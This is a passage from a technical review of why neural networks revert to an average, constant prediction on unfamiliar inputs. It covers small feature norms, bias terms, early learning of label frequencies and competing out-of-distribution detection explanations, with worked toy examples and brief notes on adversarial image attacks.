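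Practical training stops after a finite time and often uses weight decay, which may bring networks closer to the minimum-norm solution than gradient flow would in the same time. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), networks were trained on the SGEMM regression dataset with different amounts of weight decay. At 0.001, their features and weights aligned and the weights became low-rank, but at 0.0001, 0.00001 and zero, the features and weights did not align. Kang and colleagues also saw features shrink in networks that predicted age and were trained without weight decay, so a theory based on small weights may not account for all of their observations.

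The theorem also requires unfamiliar inputs to be no longer than familiar ones. Without this limit, they could produce large outputs, because in a ReLU network without biases, an input ten times as long gives an output ten times as large, even if its direction is unfamiliar. Ziomek and colleagues cite a related result that infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks extrapolate linearly. The single output is another simplification, because one dominant direction would not be enough for ten classes, even without the problem of signs.

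The theorem also assumes that unfamiliar features have only a small component along the dominant direction, without explaining why they would. Kang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, reasoning that training never optimises the network for unfamiliar inputs. Their alignment measurements support only a looser version of it, because they give the share of the squared norm in several top directions together, whereas the theorem needs the component along a single direction to be small in absolute terms.

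## Why the leftover constants resemble the average answer

Small features can explain why a network's output becomes constant, but premise 4, that this constant approximates the OCS, needs its own evidence. To test it, Kang and colleagues set the signal $W_k\phi_k$ to zero at one of the last layers of trained networks and plotted the resulting output next to the OCS.

They did this for the four-layer MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 ResNet20, each trained once with cross-entropy and once to predict rewards with squared error. In all four cases the two plots looked very similar. They report the same trends for the ImageNet ResNet50 and for the networks with batch or layer normalisation.

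The cross-entropy results are weak evidence because the classes are balanced or nearly so, and negligible constants would match the OCS equally well. The reward networks are much better evidence because negligible constants would give 0 for every class, but the OCS is −3.5. Training must therefore have put something close to −3.5 into the constants.

Even so, −3.5 is the same number repeated ten times, and none of these tasks has classes with clearly different frequencies, so the test doesn't show that the constants reflect which classes are common. The test also covers only late layers. Each choice of $k$ gives a different constant, so a match at the last layer doesn't guarantee a match at an earlier layer.

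### The average output is not the output at zero

With squared error and a bias in the last layer, training imposes a simple condition on that bias. Write $\bar h$ for the mean last-layer feature over the training set and $\bar y$ for the mean label. At a minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero:

$$\frac1N\sum_i (Wh_i + b - y_i) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \bar y - W\bar h.$$

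The network's average output on the training set, $W\bar h + b$, is therefore exactly the OCS. But premise 4 requires the output to equal the OCS when the features are zero. That output is $b$, which equals the OCS only if $W\bar h = 0$.

Suppose half the faces in a training set are 15 years old and half are 55, so the OCS is 35. The table shows two last layers that both predict every age correctly.

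| | Feature at 15 | Feature at 55 | $W$ | $b$ | Output at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−20, 20) | 35 | 35 |
| Network B | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (20, 0) | −5 | −5 |

Both satisfy the condition. Network A falls back on the mean age, and network B falls back on minus five years.

Neural collapse would favour something like network A when the classes are balanced. If the class means, measured from the origin, have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, then $\bar h$ is perpendicular to every difference between a class mean and $\bar h$. The rows of $W$ align with those differences, so $W\bar h = 0$ and $b = \bar y$. This may be why the reward networks matched the OCS so well. Equal lengths from the origin is an extra assumption, because Papyan and colleagues measured the class means from their common centre.

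The same argument suggests that the match could fail for unbalanced data. If nine tenths of the faces are 15 years old, the OCS falls to 19. Network A still satisfies the condition with a bias of 35, because $W\bar h$ is now −16. It also still predicts every age correctly, so training would not move its bias towards 19.

Cross-entropy leads to a similar condition. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the bias of class $c$ is the average probability that the network gives to $c$, minus the share of training labels in $c$. Setting it to zero gives

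$$\frac1N\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}(Wh_i + b) = \pi.$$

The predictions match the label marginal on average, but this is not the same as $\mathrm{softmax}(b) = \pi$.

Suppose the 90/10 problem has two types of picture. The common label is right for 99 percent of the first type and 1 percent of the second. For the common label to make up 90 percent overall, 90.8 percent of the pictures must be of the first type. The network does best by outputting a logit difference (common minus rare) of 4.6 for the first type and −4.6 for the second. If the two types have features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the network could use weights of 4.6 and −4.6 with no bias, or weights of 2.4 and −6.8 with a bias of 2.2. Both solutions make the same predictions on familiar pictures, and both satisfy the condition. When the features vanish, the solution with no bias gives an even split, and the solution with a bias of 2.2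 gives the OCS.

The squares of the weights and bias add up to 42 in the first solution and 57 in the second, so a preference for small parameters would favour the first. But the first solution's constant is the even split, which is wrong here.

### What the margin points determine

Kang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for premise 4 in their Proposition 4.2. They take the bias-free ReLU network from their theorem, add a single bias $b$ to its output, and train it by gradient flow on the exponential loss. The proposition states that if the weights and the bias converge in direction, then

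$$b \propto \sum_{k\in\mathcal M} y_k,$$

where $\mathcal M$ contains the margin points, the training examples that the network classifies correctly by the smallest amount.

The reasoning starts from the gradient. Each example pushes the bias towards its own label, with a force proportional to its loss $e^{-y_i(f(x_i)+b)}$. Late in training the smallest margins dominate the loss, so only the margin points still push. If they all push equally hard, the bias moves in the direction of the sum of their labels. (The printed definition leaves the bias out of the margin, but the proof only works if the margin includes it.)

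Kang and colleagues conclude that the bias will approximate the OCS if the margin points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. That is a strong condition. Suppose a training set has 900 positive and 100 negative examples, so the OCS is $\tfrac12\ln 9 \approx 1.10$. If the margin contains 18 positive and 2 negative examples, the sum is 16 and the bias is positive, like the OCS. If it contains 20 of each, the sum is zero and the bias has no particular sign. If it contains 2 positive and 18 negative, the bias is negative, unlike the OCS.

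The margin doesn't have to reflect the whole dataset. The margin points are the examples closest to the boundary between the classes, and they lie on both sides of it no matter how many examples are farther away. Adding 10,000 easy positive examples would raise the OCS to 2.35 without changing the margin points.

The result also gives only a direction, which for a single number means a sign. According to the proof, the bias keeps growing, so even in the favourable case it would pass 1.10. A bias of 5 has the right sign, but under the exponential loss it is the best constant for a dataset with 22,000 positive examples for every negative one.

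The margin points also don't always push equally hard. For example, when the network $wx + b$ is trained on a positive example at $x = 1$ and a negative one at $x = 0.5$, gradient flow drives $(w, b)$ in the direction of $(4, -3)$, where both examples have the same margin. The labels sum to zero, but the bias is negative. The ratio of the margins tends to 1, but a small fixed difference remains between them, so the loss on the positive example stays at about 11/14 of the loss on the negative one. The correct sum weights each label by its example's share of the remaining loss.

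In deeper networks, the bias and the weights also grow at different rates. Doubling every parameter of an $L$-layer network multiplies $f(x)$ by $2^L$ but the final bias only by 2. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues extended the theory of gradient flow to such networks in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2022). They proved that under certain conditions, gradient flow keeps down the norm of only some of the parameters, which in an ordinary fully connected network can be the last-layer biases alone. One condition is that the network can't separate the training data without those parameters. They conjecture that if it can, training discards them. A deep network can usually separate its training data without a final bias, so under this conjecture the bias would usually become negligible relative to the outputs. Their simulations of small linear models fit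 the conjecture.

For networks that apply layer normalisation just before the classifier, Kunin and colleagues arrive at a different limiting problem: minimise

$$\sum_c \|w_c\|^2 + \|b\|^2$$

subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example. They prove that if the network is flexible enough, every global optimum shows neural collapse. The frequencies of the classes don't appear in this problem, which only requires at least one example of each class. If we take one example per class and add up their margins over all the competing classes, the biases cancel. A non-zero bias therefore only increases the norm, and at the optimum all the biases are zero, whether the classes are split 50/50 or 90/10.

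These results describe the bias relative to parameters that grow without limit. They are consistent with a bias that settles at 1.10 while the outputs on familiar inputs reach 100, but they give no reason to expect it. Kunin and colleagues also point out that this late phase of training is slow and may only become visible at impractically low losses. The constants in a real network could therefore depend more on earlier training.

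### Networks learn the average first

There is good evidence that networks pass through the OCS near the start of training. Rubruck and colleagues studied this in linear networks, where they could calculate the whole course of learning. Their task had eight inputs, each with several labels arranged in a hierarchy, so some labels applied to more inputs than others. Each input was a vector with a single 1 and seven 0s, and no two inputs had the 1 in the same position.

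A linear network trained on squared error learns its task as a set of separate modes, each of which connects one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs. In a two-layer network with small initial weights, the strength of a mode at time $t$ is

$$a(t) = \frac{s/d}{1-\left(1-\dfrac{s}{d\,a_0}\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}.$$

Here $a_0$ is the initial strength, $\tau$ sets the time scale, $s$ is the mode's singular value in the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, and $d$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the input correlations. The strength follows an S-shaped curve from $a_0$ to $s/d$, and rises sooner when $s$ is larger.

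One of these modes connects the average input to the average output. Its underlying pattern has the same value for every example, and Rubruck and colleagues call this pattern the constant mode. A bias in the first layer is equivalent to an extra input that equals 1 for every example. With $N$ inputs of the kind used here, the bias multiplies the singular value of the constant mode by $\sqrt{N+1}$, which is 3 for eight inputs. As a result, the network learns the average output well before the details, even if the bias starts at zero.

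The constant mode provably has the largest singular value when all similarities between examples are positive and every example has the same total similarity to the others, for both inputs and labels. Natural datasets meet this condition only approximately.

A bias in the output layer acts even faster, because its effect doesn't pass through small initial weights. At the start of training, $W\bar h$ is close to zero, so the condition $b = \bar y - W\bar h$ is nearly $b = \bar y$, and the bias first moves toward the OCS. Once the weights have grown, the condition fixes only the sum of $b$ and $W\bar h$, and the bias can move away from the OCS.

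Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, behaved similarly. Rubruck and colleagues trained them on a version of the hierarchical task in which eight classes of MNIST digits replaced the eight inputs. Early in training, before the networks learned to tell the digits apart, they gave almost the same output for every digit, and this output approached the OCS. The same happened with CIFAR-10 pictures and with celebrity photographs labeled with 40 facial attributes.

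Another experiment used two digits, one twice as common as the other, and trained with both squared error and cross-entropy. The OCS was therefore a 67/33 split rather than an even one. With cross-entropy, the average output was already fairly close to the OCS before training, and training moved it closer.

Randomly initialized networks do not always start so near the OCS. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) reports that large untrained networks tend to give high probabilities to a few classes and almost none to the rest. On balanced data, a network that starts this way has to learn the uniform prediction during training because it does not start near it.

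Language models also go through this phase. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), the predictions of four models first approached the token frequencies in the training text, then moved away from them as the models learned to use context.

Rubruck and colleagues found signs that people learn in the same order. Ten participants spent three days learning which three plants belonged to each of eight planets. Early on, they became worse at rejecting incorrect plants from the top level of the hierarchy, where each plant belonged to the most planets. They chose common answers too readily, as the networks with biases did. A second group of 46 people recruited online learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. The experiment doesn't show whether the participants had something like a bias term or were responding to similarities between the pictures.

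### The average without a bias

For networks, Rubruck and colleagues separated these two explanations. They removed all the biases from their convolutional networks and trained them on the digits again, and the outputs still moved towards the OCS early in training. They then placed each class of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that digits from different classes no longer overlapped. Without biases or correlations between classes, the early movement towards the OCS disappeared.

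Ordinary images have a lot in common. When Rubruck and colleagues compared 100 MNIST images from all ten classes, a single pattern with nearly the same value for every image dominated the similarities. The same was true of CIFAR-10 and the celebrity photographs. A network can use this shared part of the image in place of a bias by learning to map it to the average output.

A ReLU network without biases outputs zero when its signal vanishes, so the bias-free networks' accumulated constants were zero throughout. These networks still learned the OCS. For premise 4, this means that early learning of the OCS is not by itself evidence that the OCS ends up in the constants.

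The linear theory allows us to calculate how much of it does. At the end of training, the formula above gives each mode a strength of $s/d$. For $N$ inputs with nothing in common except the bias, this makes the network's effective bias

$$b = \frac{N}{N+1}\,\bar y.$$

With eight inputs, the bias contains 89 percent of the OCS, and setting the rest of the signal to zero would give nearly the right constant. This supports premise 4, but it depends on the inputs sharing nothing else. Suppose we add one more feature that equals $c$ for every input. The bias then becomes

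$$b = \frac{N}{N(1+c^2)+1}\,\bar y.$$

If $c$ is 3, the bias contains only 10 percent of the OCS, and the weight on the shared feature supplies another 89 percent. The network's predictions on familiar inputs don't change. On an unfamiliar input, it would output almost the whole OCS if the shared feature were still present, and a tenth of the OCS if that feature were also missing.

Translation models appear to be an extreme case. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, trained transformers to translate into and out of English. After a few hundred updates, the models' predictions were close to the token frequencies regardless of context. But the final-layer bias, the obvious place to store those frequencies, hardly changed throughout training, across datasets and random seeds. In models whose bias started at zero, $\mathrm{softmax}(b)$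 therefore remained almost uniform, far from the label marginal.

When Meister and colleagues removed the bias from these models after training, the models still gave higher probabilities to frequent tokens, so the frequencies must have been stored elsewhere. They also trained models whose bias started at the logarithm of the token frequencies. These biases also hardly changed during training, but removing them made the models give lower probabilities to frequent tokens. The final constants depended on how the researchers initialised them rather than on what the model learned.

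The calculation with the shared feature suggests why. The vector that reaches the last layer of a transformer has hundreds of entries. If all contexts share even a moderately large component of this vector, small changes to the weights that multiply it can shift the logits much more than an equally small change to the bias. The weights would then learn the token frequencies before the bias changed much.

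This is strong evidence against premise 4 at the last layer, but not necessarily at earlier ones. The final weight matrix could turn the learned constants in layer normalisation into token frequencies. Setting the signal to zero before the last normalisation might therefore still produce the OCS, but Meister and colleagues did not test this.

Many recent models have no bias terms in which to store an average answer. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) examined 18 large pretrained models and found that 13 had none. In a model with no other additive constants, a signal of exactly zero gives equal logits and therefore a uniform prediction, which is a poor constant prediction for text. Such a model can fall back to predicting token frequencies only if some part of its internal signal remains. The token-frequency direction that Liu and colleagues found could be that part,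 but it would have to stay large on unfamiliar text while the rest of the signal shrank. Kang and colleagues' explanation requires the whole signal to shrink.

Nobody appears to have tracked the accumulated constants in image classifiers from the early OCS phase to the end of training. The most useful test would use classes with very unequal frequencies and compare the zero-signal output with the label marginal at several layers.

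## Other explanations of the small norms

Kang and colleagues attribute reversion to small features, which shrink the signal so that the constants determine the output. Reversion can't cause the small features inside a trained network, because the network computes its features before its output. For example, changing the last layer's bias after training would change the predictions but not the features.

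An output close to the OCS doesn't imply short features either. For example, we can remove the bias from the toy classifier in the first section, which has rows $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and assume that cats and dogs are equally common. The feature $(10, 10)$ has a length of about 14, but it lies in the null space of the weights, so the output is an even split, which is the OCS. If the classes were split 90/10 instead, the same classifier would need a feature at least 0.78 long to output the OCS, because the logits would have to differ by 2.2.

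Reversion could explain the small norms only through training. Something other than small features would have to make the network output the OCS on unfamiliar inputs, and training would have to favor small features among the many that produce this output. The ordinary loss does neither directly, because it is computed only on the training inputs. It might do so indirectly if some training pictures are too blurred to classify. The best prediction for those pictures would be close to the label marginal, and if the network learns to give them small features, it might do the same for unfamiliar pictures.

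One could test this with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give uniform predictions on a separate set of outliers. If this training also shortened the features of new kinds of outlier, the network would have learned to produce small norms from being trained to give a particular output.

Kang and colleagues report exceptions for adversarial digits and for faces with impulse noise, but norms and predictions still moved together there: features grew and predictions moved away from the OCS. This correlation could come from a common cause, such as how much the input contains of what the network detects. A more informative test would be to stretch the features of unfamiliar inputs to the length typical of familiar ones, without changing their direction, and then run the remaining layers. The predictions should move well away from the OCS if only the length was responsible, but stay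 near it if the features also point in directions that the later layers barely use.

### Features that stay near their starting point

*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) contains an explanation based on how features move during training. In a network with random initial weights, the features of all inputs usually lie close to a single point $F^*$, known in the paper as the feature space singularity. Training moves the features of the training data away from this point, but the features of inputs unlike the training data hardly move, so they remain clustered around it.

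Their derivation takes two steps. Let $F_\theta(x)$ be the feature of input $x$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights below that layer. Let $g_m$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the feature of training example $x_m$, so that $-g_m$ is the direction in which this feature should move to lower the loss. Under gradient flow, the weights change as

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_m \left(\frac{\partial F_\theta(x_m)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\mathsf T} g_m.$$

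By the chain rule, the feature of any other input $x$ then moves as

$$\frac{dF_\theta(x)}{dt} = -\sum_m \Theta_t(x, x_m)\, g_m, \qquad \Theta_t(x, x_m) = \frac{\partial F_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\partial F_\theta(x_m)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\mathsf T}.$$

The errors $g_m$ are the same for every $x$. Only the kernel $\Theta_t$ differs, and it measures how far an update made for $x_m$ also moves $x$. Adding up the movement over all of training gives the distance from the starting point. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel (then called the neural tangent kernel) stays fixed during training, and the distance becomes the size of a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples.

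For example, the kernel of a single linear layer, $F(x) = Wx$, is the dot product $x \cdot x_m$. Suppose the only training input is $(1, 0)$. Training then changes the output at $(0.6, 0.8)$ by 60 percent as much as the output at $(1, 0)$, and it does not change the output at $(0, 1)$. But it changes the output at $(6, 8)$ six times as much as the output at $(1, 0)$, which is why Huang and colleagues restrict their claim to inputs of bounded size.

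They tracked these movements in LeNet, a small image network, while it learned MNIST digits. The unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. Before training, the last-layer features of digits and clothing were indistinguishable. During training, the digit features moved faster than the clothing features, and by the end they had spread out while the clothing features stayed near where they started.

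The distance from $F^*$ also seems to vary gradually with how familiar an input is. In a network trained on photographs of celebrities, the images nearest to $F^*$ were not faces. Farther out were things that only resemble faces, then poor photographs of faces, and finally good ones. In a network trained on ImageNet, this distance detected corrupted images better as the corruption increased, a test closer to the covariate shift that Kang and colleagues study. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN was 99.5 percent, compared with 89.9 percent for softmax confidence. However, the detector behind these figures combines several layers, using weights fitted to examples of the shift it has to detect, so its accuracy is only a loose test of the explanation. It also estimates $F^*$ from the trained network's features for random noise, which shows where unfamiliar inputs end up after training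 but not whether they were there before it.

Besides the kernel, conflicting training examples can keep a feature in place. If $x$ resembles a cat and a dog equally, and their errors point in opposite directions, their effects on the feature of $x$ cancel.

More importantly, staying near $F^*$ makes a feature short only if $F^*$ is near the origin, and the derivation doesn't require that. Suppose every feature starts at $(3, 0)$ and the unfamiliar ones stay near it. The familiar ones end up longer than the unfamiliar ones if training moves them to $(3, 4)$, but shorter if it moves them to $(1, 0)$.

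Weight decay, which the derivation leaves out, would move the starting point closer to the origin. In a ReLU network without biases, halving all the weights shrinks the features after four layers to a sixteenth of their length. The loss counteracts this for familiar inputs by pushing their features outwards, but features that training doesn't push outwards would shrink. Weight decay can't explain why features shrank in the age networks, however, because those networks were trained without it.

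The explanation also doesn't show why the prediction would be the OCS. If all unfamiliar features sit at $F^*$, the later layers turn them into one constant prediction, but it could be any constant. Early learning of the OCS may explain this. If the first updates move the features of nearly all images together, and later updates mostly move those of familiar images, the features of an unfamiliar image would stay at the point they reached during the network's OCS phase rather than at their random starting point. Huang and colleagues don't make this argument, and it would only work if the later layers kept mapping that point to the OCS.

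### The norm as a hidden classifier's confidence

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) relate the norm to confidence in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They use the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of a feature's entries, instead of the Euclidean length.

In a ReLU network without biases, the logits are $C(x)\,a$, where $a$ is the feature at some hidden layer and the matrix $C(x)$ combines the later weights with the pattern of active units (those that the ReLU has not set to zero). At the last hidden layer, $C$ is the classifier's weight matrix. Park and colleagues replace every positive entry of $C$ with $+1$ and every other entry with $-1$. They call the result a hidden classifier, and its rows $b_k$ give the scores $b_k \cdot a$.

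After a ReLU, no entry of $a$ is negative, so no choice of signs can give a score above the plain sum of the entries:

$$b_k \cdot a \le \|a\|_1.$$

The two sides are equal when $b_k$ has a $+1$ for every active unit. Park and colleagues argue that training makes this true for the correct class by aligning the active units with the positive weights. The norm then equals the hidden classifier's highest score.

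For example, let the signs be $(1, 1, -1, 1)$ for cat and $(-1, -1, 1, -1)$ for dog.

| Feature $a$ | Cat score | Dog score | $\lVert a\rVert_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0, 1) | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (5, 0, 5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The feature in the top row belongs to a familiar cat, and its norm equals its cat score. The other two could belong to unfamiliar inputs. Both have a confidence of zero, but only one is short. A feature can have low confidence and still have a large norm, because active units with opposite signs can cancel, as in $(10, 10)$ above. Park and colleagues' corollary therefore assumes that the unfamiliar input's confidence is lower by more than the possible cancellation. They take the low confidence from existing theory on classifiers, so their argument reduces the question of why unfamiliar features are short to the question of why hidden classifiers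 are less confident about them.

The conversion works fairly well in practice. In a fully connected network with five hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the hidden classifiers became more accurate during training, and the gap between the norm and the highest score narrowed. In a ResNet-18, the hidden classifier's confidence separated CIFAR-10 from five unfamiliar datasets with an average AUROC of 94 percent, compared with 92 percent for the norm.

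The argument doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five labellings. They compared its feature norms on unfamiliar images with its norms on the training images, and then with its norms on new CIFAR-10 images.

| Labelling | Separates training images from unfamiliar ones? | Does this carry over to new CIFAR-10 images? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classes | Yes | Yes |
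| A separate label for each image | Yes | No |
| The same, with altered copies of each image | Yes | Yes |
| Random labels, 0 or 1 | Yes | No |
| One label for all images | No | Nothing to carry over |

Large norms therefore require a task in which the network has to tell inputs apart, even if the labels are meaningless. When every input has the same label, the OCS is already a perfect prediction, so the network doesn't need any information from the input.

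The result for random labels is the most surprising because a new CIFAR-10 cat comes from the training distribution, yet it does not reliably get the long features of a training cat. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, random labels give similar cats opposing errors, so the pushes on a new cat mostly cancel, while each training image still gets a push from its own error. This kind of norm indicates whether the network has learned something that applies to the input, which can differ from whether the input is likely under the training distribution.

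Park and colleagues also report networks in which the norm shrinks little on unfamiliar images. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the norm after average pooling gave an AUROC of 87 percent. In another ResNet-50, which had a small extra network called a projection head on top, the norm of the head's hidden layer gave only 58 percent. Dividing that norm by the number of active units raised the AUROC to 92 percent. So the total activation in the projection head was nearly as large for unfamiliar images as for familiar ones, but it was spread over more units.

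### Missing familiar features

According to the familiarity hypothesis, classifiers recognise a new kind of object mostly by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Many units in a trained network respond to particular patterns, such as fur or a wheel. An object from a new class has fewer of these patterns, so fewer units respond strongly. This lowers the feature norm and the logits.

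The proponents of the hypothesis counted active units in a DenseNet trained on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Pictures from these six classes produced about ten activations above 1, and pictures from the other four produced about six. The new classes matched or exceeded the familiar ones only in the number of very weak activations. This fits Park and colleagues' observation that familiar inputs leave more units switched off. Familiar pictures seem to produce a few strong activations, and unfamiliar ones many weak ones.

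A more direct test used photographs with a known outline for each object, which let the researchers blur only the object. They trained a network on eight classes and held back seven others. A unit whose activation falls when the object is blurred must respond to the object and not just to its background. The researchers then divided the fall in the highest logit on new classes among the types of unit. Nearly all the variation between pictures came from units that respond to the object's presence and have a positive weight for the predicted class. In the picture with the lowest logit, these units accounted for 6.2 of a total fall of 7.5.

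Still, the highest logit separated familiar from new classes with an AUROC of only 67 percent in this experiment, so the breakdown explains a fairly weak signal. The hypothesis also implies that hiding part of a familiar object should make it look new. Blurring the familiar objects lowered the AUROC to 54 percent, close to chance.

The number of patterns a network has learned should also matter. With ten CIFAR-100 classes treated as familiar and ten others as new, adding 80 more classes to the training set raised the AUROC from 76 to 89 percent. Even then, the new classes produced fewer strong activations than the familiar ones.

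Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested a further prediction, that small deliberate changes to an image can easily add familiar features. They used a network trained on 20 classes of TinyImageNet, with 180 new classes. A single step of a standard attack raised the typical highest logit above the 99th percentile of its normal range, but attacks meant to lower it could not push it below the 1st percentile. When the attacker altered only images from new classes, repeated steps reduced the AUROC to 1 percent, so nearly every new image looked more familiar than the familiar ones.

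The prediction was correct, but that doesn't support the familiarity hypothesis over its rivals. Kang and colleagues suggest that adversarial changes align features with the weights, which would have the same effect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which new classes that closely resemble training classes tend to get confident wrong answers. All the explanations allow for this failure. A new breed of dog has most of the features of a dog, and its gradients resemble those of the dogs in the training set.

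Most of this evidence comes from new classes. Under covariate shift, the hypothesis implies that the norm depends on which patterns remain in the input. A sketch of a cat keeps the ears but loses the fur, so its features should shrink less in a network that relies on shape than in one that relies on texture. A unit can also respond to the absence of a pattern, and such units would become more active on unfamiliar inputs. The hypothesis therefore implies small norms only if most units respond to the presence of a pattern.

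### The starting point, the origin or the training mean

The explanations make different claims about where unfamiliar features end up, what kind of training the effect needs, and how it changes with depth.

| Explanation | Where unfamiliar features gather | Training it needs | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor alignment (Kang and colleagues) | $W\phi$ near the origin | Any that concentrates weights in a few directions | Shrinkage grows |
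| Left behind (Huang and colleagues) | Near the starting point | Any that moves familiar features | Varies with the layer and the shift |
| Hidden classifier (Park and colleagues) | No particular point, but small norm | Any that tells inputs apart | Norm separates better in deeper layers |
| Familiarity hypothesis | Few strong activations, so nearer the origin | Any that teaches useful patterns | No prediction |

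Published plots often show unfamiliar features in the middle, surrounded by the familiar classes, but a feature in the middle of a plot does not necessarily have a small norm. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, so the centre of the plot is the mean of the plotted features, not the origin. Other popular methods, such as t-SNE, distort distances so much that the centre has no fixed meaning.

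The difference matters because features at the training mean would produce reversion without premise 4. As the previous section showed, a network trained with squared error and a final bias satisfies $W\bar h + b = \bar y$, so the mean training feature $\bar h$ gives exactly the OCS. In network B from that section, which predicted ages from the features $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, the mean feature $(2, 0)$ gives an age of 35, the zero feature gives −5, and a starting point of $(0.5, 0)$ would give 5.

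Features at the mean can also have a small norm. If ten classes have perpendicular means of equal length, the overall mean is 32 percent as long as a class mean. Either case would therefore produce a small norm and an output near the OCS. Angles can distinguish the two cases, because the overall mean has a cosine of 0.32 with every class mean. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that Ben Ammar and colleagues studied, the average unfamiliar feature's cosines with the class means tended towards zero, which is evidence against the training-mean explanation in that network.

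The evidence on depth is mixed. Kang and colleagues found that the loss of magnitude grew towards the output, and Park and colleagues found that the norm separated unfamiliar inputs better in the deeper layers of a ResNet-18. The effect of depth on Huang and colleagues' distance depended on the shift. Dogs and other ImageNet pictures had similar distances in the early layers and different distances in later ones, but CIFAR-10 and SVHN had different distances in every layer. A plausible reason is that pictures from the same dataset share simple properties such as colour and sharpness, which the early layers detect.

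### Which explanations are compatible

For a single layer, being poorly aligned and being left behind by training are nearly the same thing. The trained matrix is $W_0 + \Delta W$, where $W_0$ contains the random starting weights and $\Delta W$ is the change from training. Without weight decay, every row of $\Delta W$ is a combination of the training features that reached the layer. If a feature $\phi$ is perpendicular to all of them, $\Delta W\phi = 0$ and the layer's response is still $W_0\phi$. Huang and colleagues describe this as a feature that training has not moved, and Kang and colleagues as one that lies outside the learned directions. The two accounts differ only on $W_0\phi$, which stays in place if the input is simply left behind but must be small, or become small, for the signal to vanish.

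The familiarity hypothesis and the hidden classifier are also compatible. If an unfamiliar object lacks the patterns behind the positive weights, the hidden classifier's score falls, and so does the norm unless other units compensate. The missing patterns may also explain why a feature aligns poorly with the next matrix. The three explanations describe the same event in terms of units, scores and directions, respectively.

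Huang and colleagues' explanation requires training to pull familiar features more strongly than unfamiliar ones. A pull towards the classes is not enough by itself. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, moved features towards class regions after training and found a rule that improved detection on validation data from one source but worsened it on the target benchmarks. They prove that for small changes, the effect on AUROC depends on how much more the familiar score rises than the unfamiliar one in pairs whose scores were initially equal. They used only the directions of features, so their results concern the pull and not the norms.

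Tracking absolute norms through training could show whether unfamiliar features shrink or are just left behind as familiar ones grow. Kang and colleagues' ratio can't distinguish the two, because it would end up the same if familiar features grew from length 1 to 4 while unfamiliar ones stayed at 1, or if familiar features stayed at 4 while unfamiliar ones shrank to 1. Park and colleagues provide some evidence that unfamiliar features can shrink. With weight decay, norms fell overall during training, but familiar features remained clearly longer. If both kinds of feature started at similar lengths, the unfamiliar ones must have become shorter, and being left behind can't explain that without the added effect of weight decay.

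A cleaner experiment would train the same network with and without weight decay, from small and from large initial weights, and measure how far the features of unfamiliar inputs end up from their initial values, from the origin and from the training mean. Changing the initial biases instead would not help, because a layer whose signal vanishes outputs $\sigma(b)$, which is also roughly where its features start when the initial weights are small.

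Training a network on random labels with a 90/10 split would test the explanations of the small norms separately from the explanation of the output. Park and colleagues' evidence suggests that the network would give larger features to the training images it has memorised than to new images, even though the labels carry no information. If its predictions for new images also settled at 90/10, reversion to the OCS would not depend on the network having learned anything general about the pictures. If they settled anywhere else, such as 50/50, the features would have shrunk without the constants storing the average answer.

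## Where the pattern breaks

### Adversarial digits and noisy faces

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to reversion, and in both, the features grew as the inputs became less familiar. In the first, they trained a digit classifier on MNIST with cross-entropy and altered its test digits with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary test digits, but their predictions were farther from the OCS and their features were longer at every layer.

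This contradicts premise 2, that unfamiliar features lose magnitude. Kang and colleagues suggest that premise 1 fails first, because the attack searches for changes that the weights respond to. They give no alignment measurements for these digits, but a simple linear case makes the idea plausible. Suppose a score is the dot product of a 784-pixel image with a weight vector whose entries all have size $m$. If every pixel shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the shift aligns perfectly with the weights and the score changes by $784\,\epsilon m$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the score by only $28\,\epsilon m$, although a person would see faint noise in both cases.

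Hein and colleagues ran a similar attack on pictures with no object in them. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then smoothing the result. They then changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible. The table shows the average confidence of their normally trained networks.

| Training data | Ordinary test images | Noise | Noise after the attack |
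|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

All four networks are less confident on plain noise than on real images, which roughly fits reversion. But very close to each noise image is another meaningless image on which the network is completely confident. Reversion can therefore describe only typical unfamiliar inputs, and it doesn't protect against someone who chooses the input.

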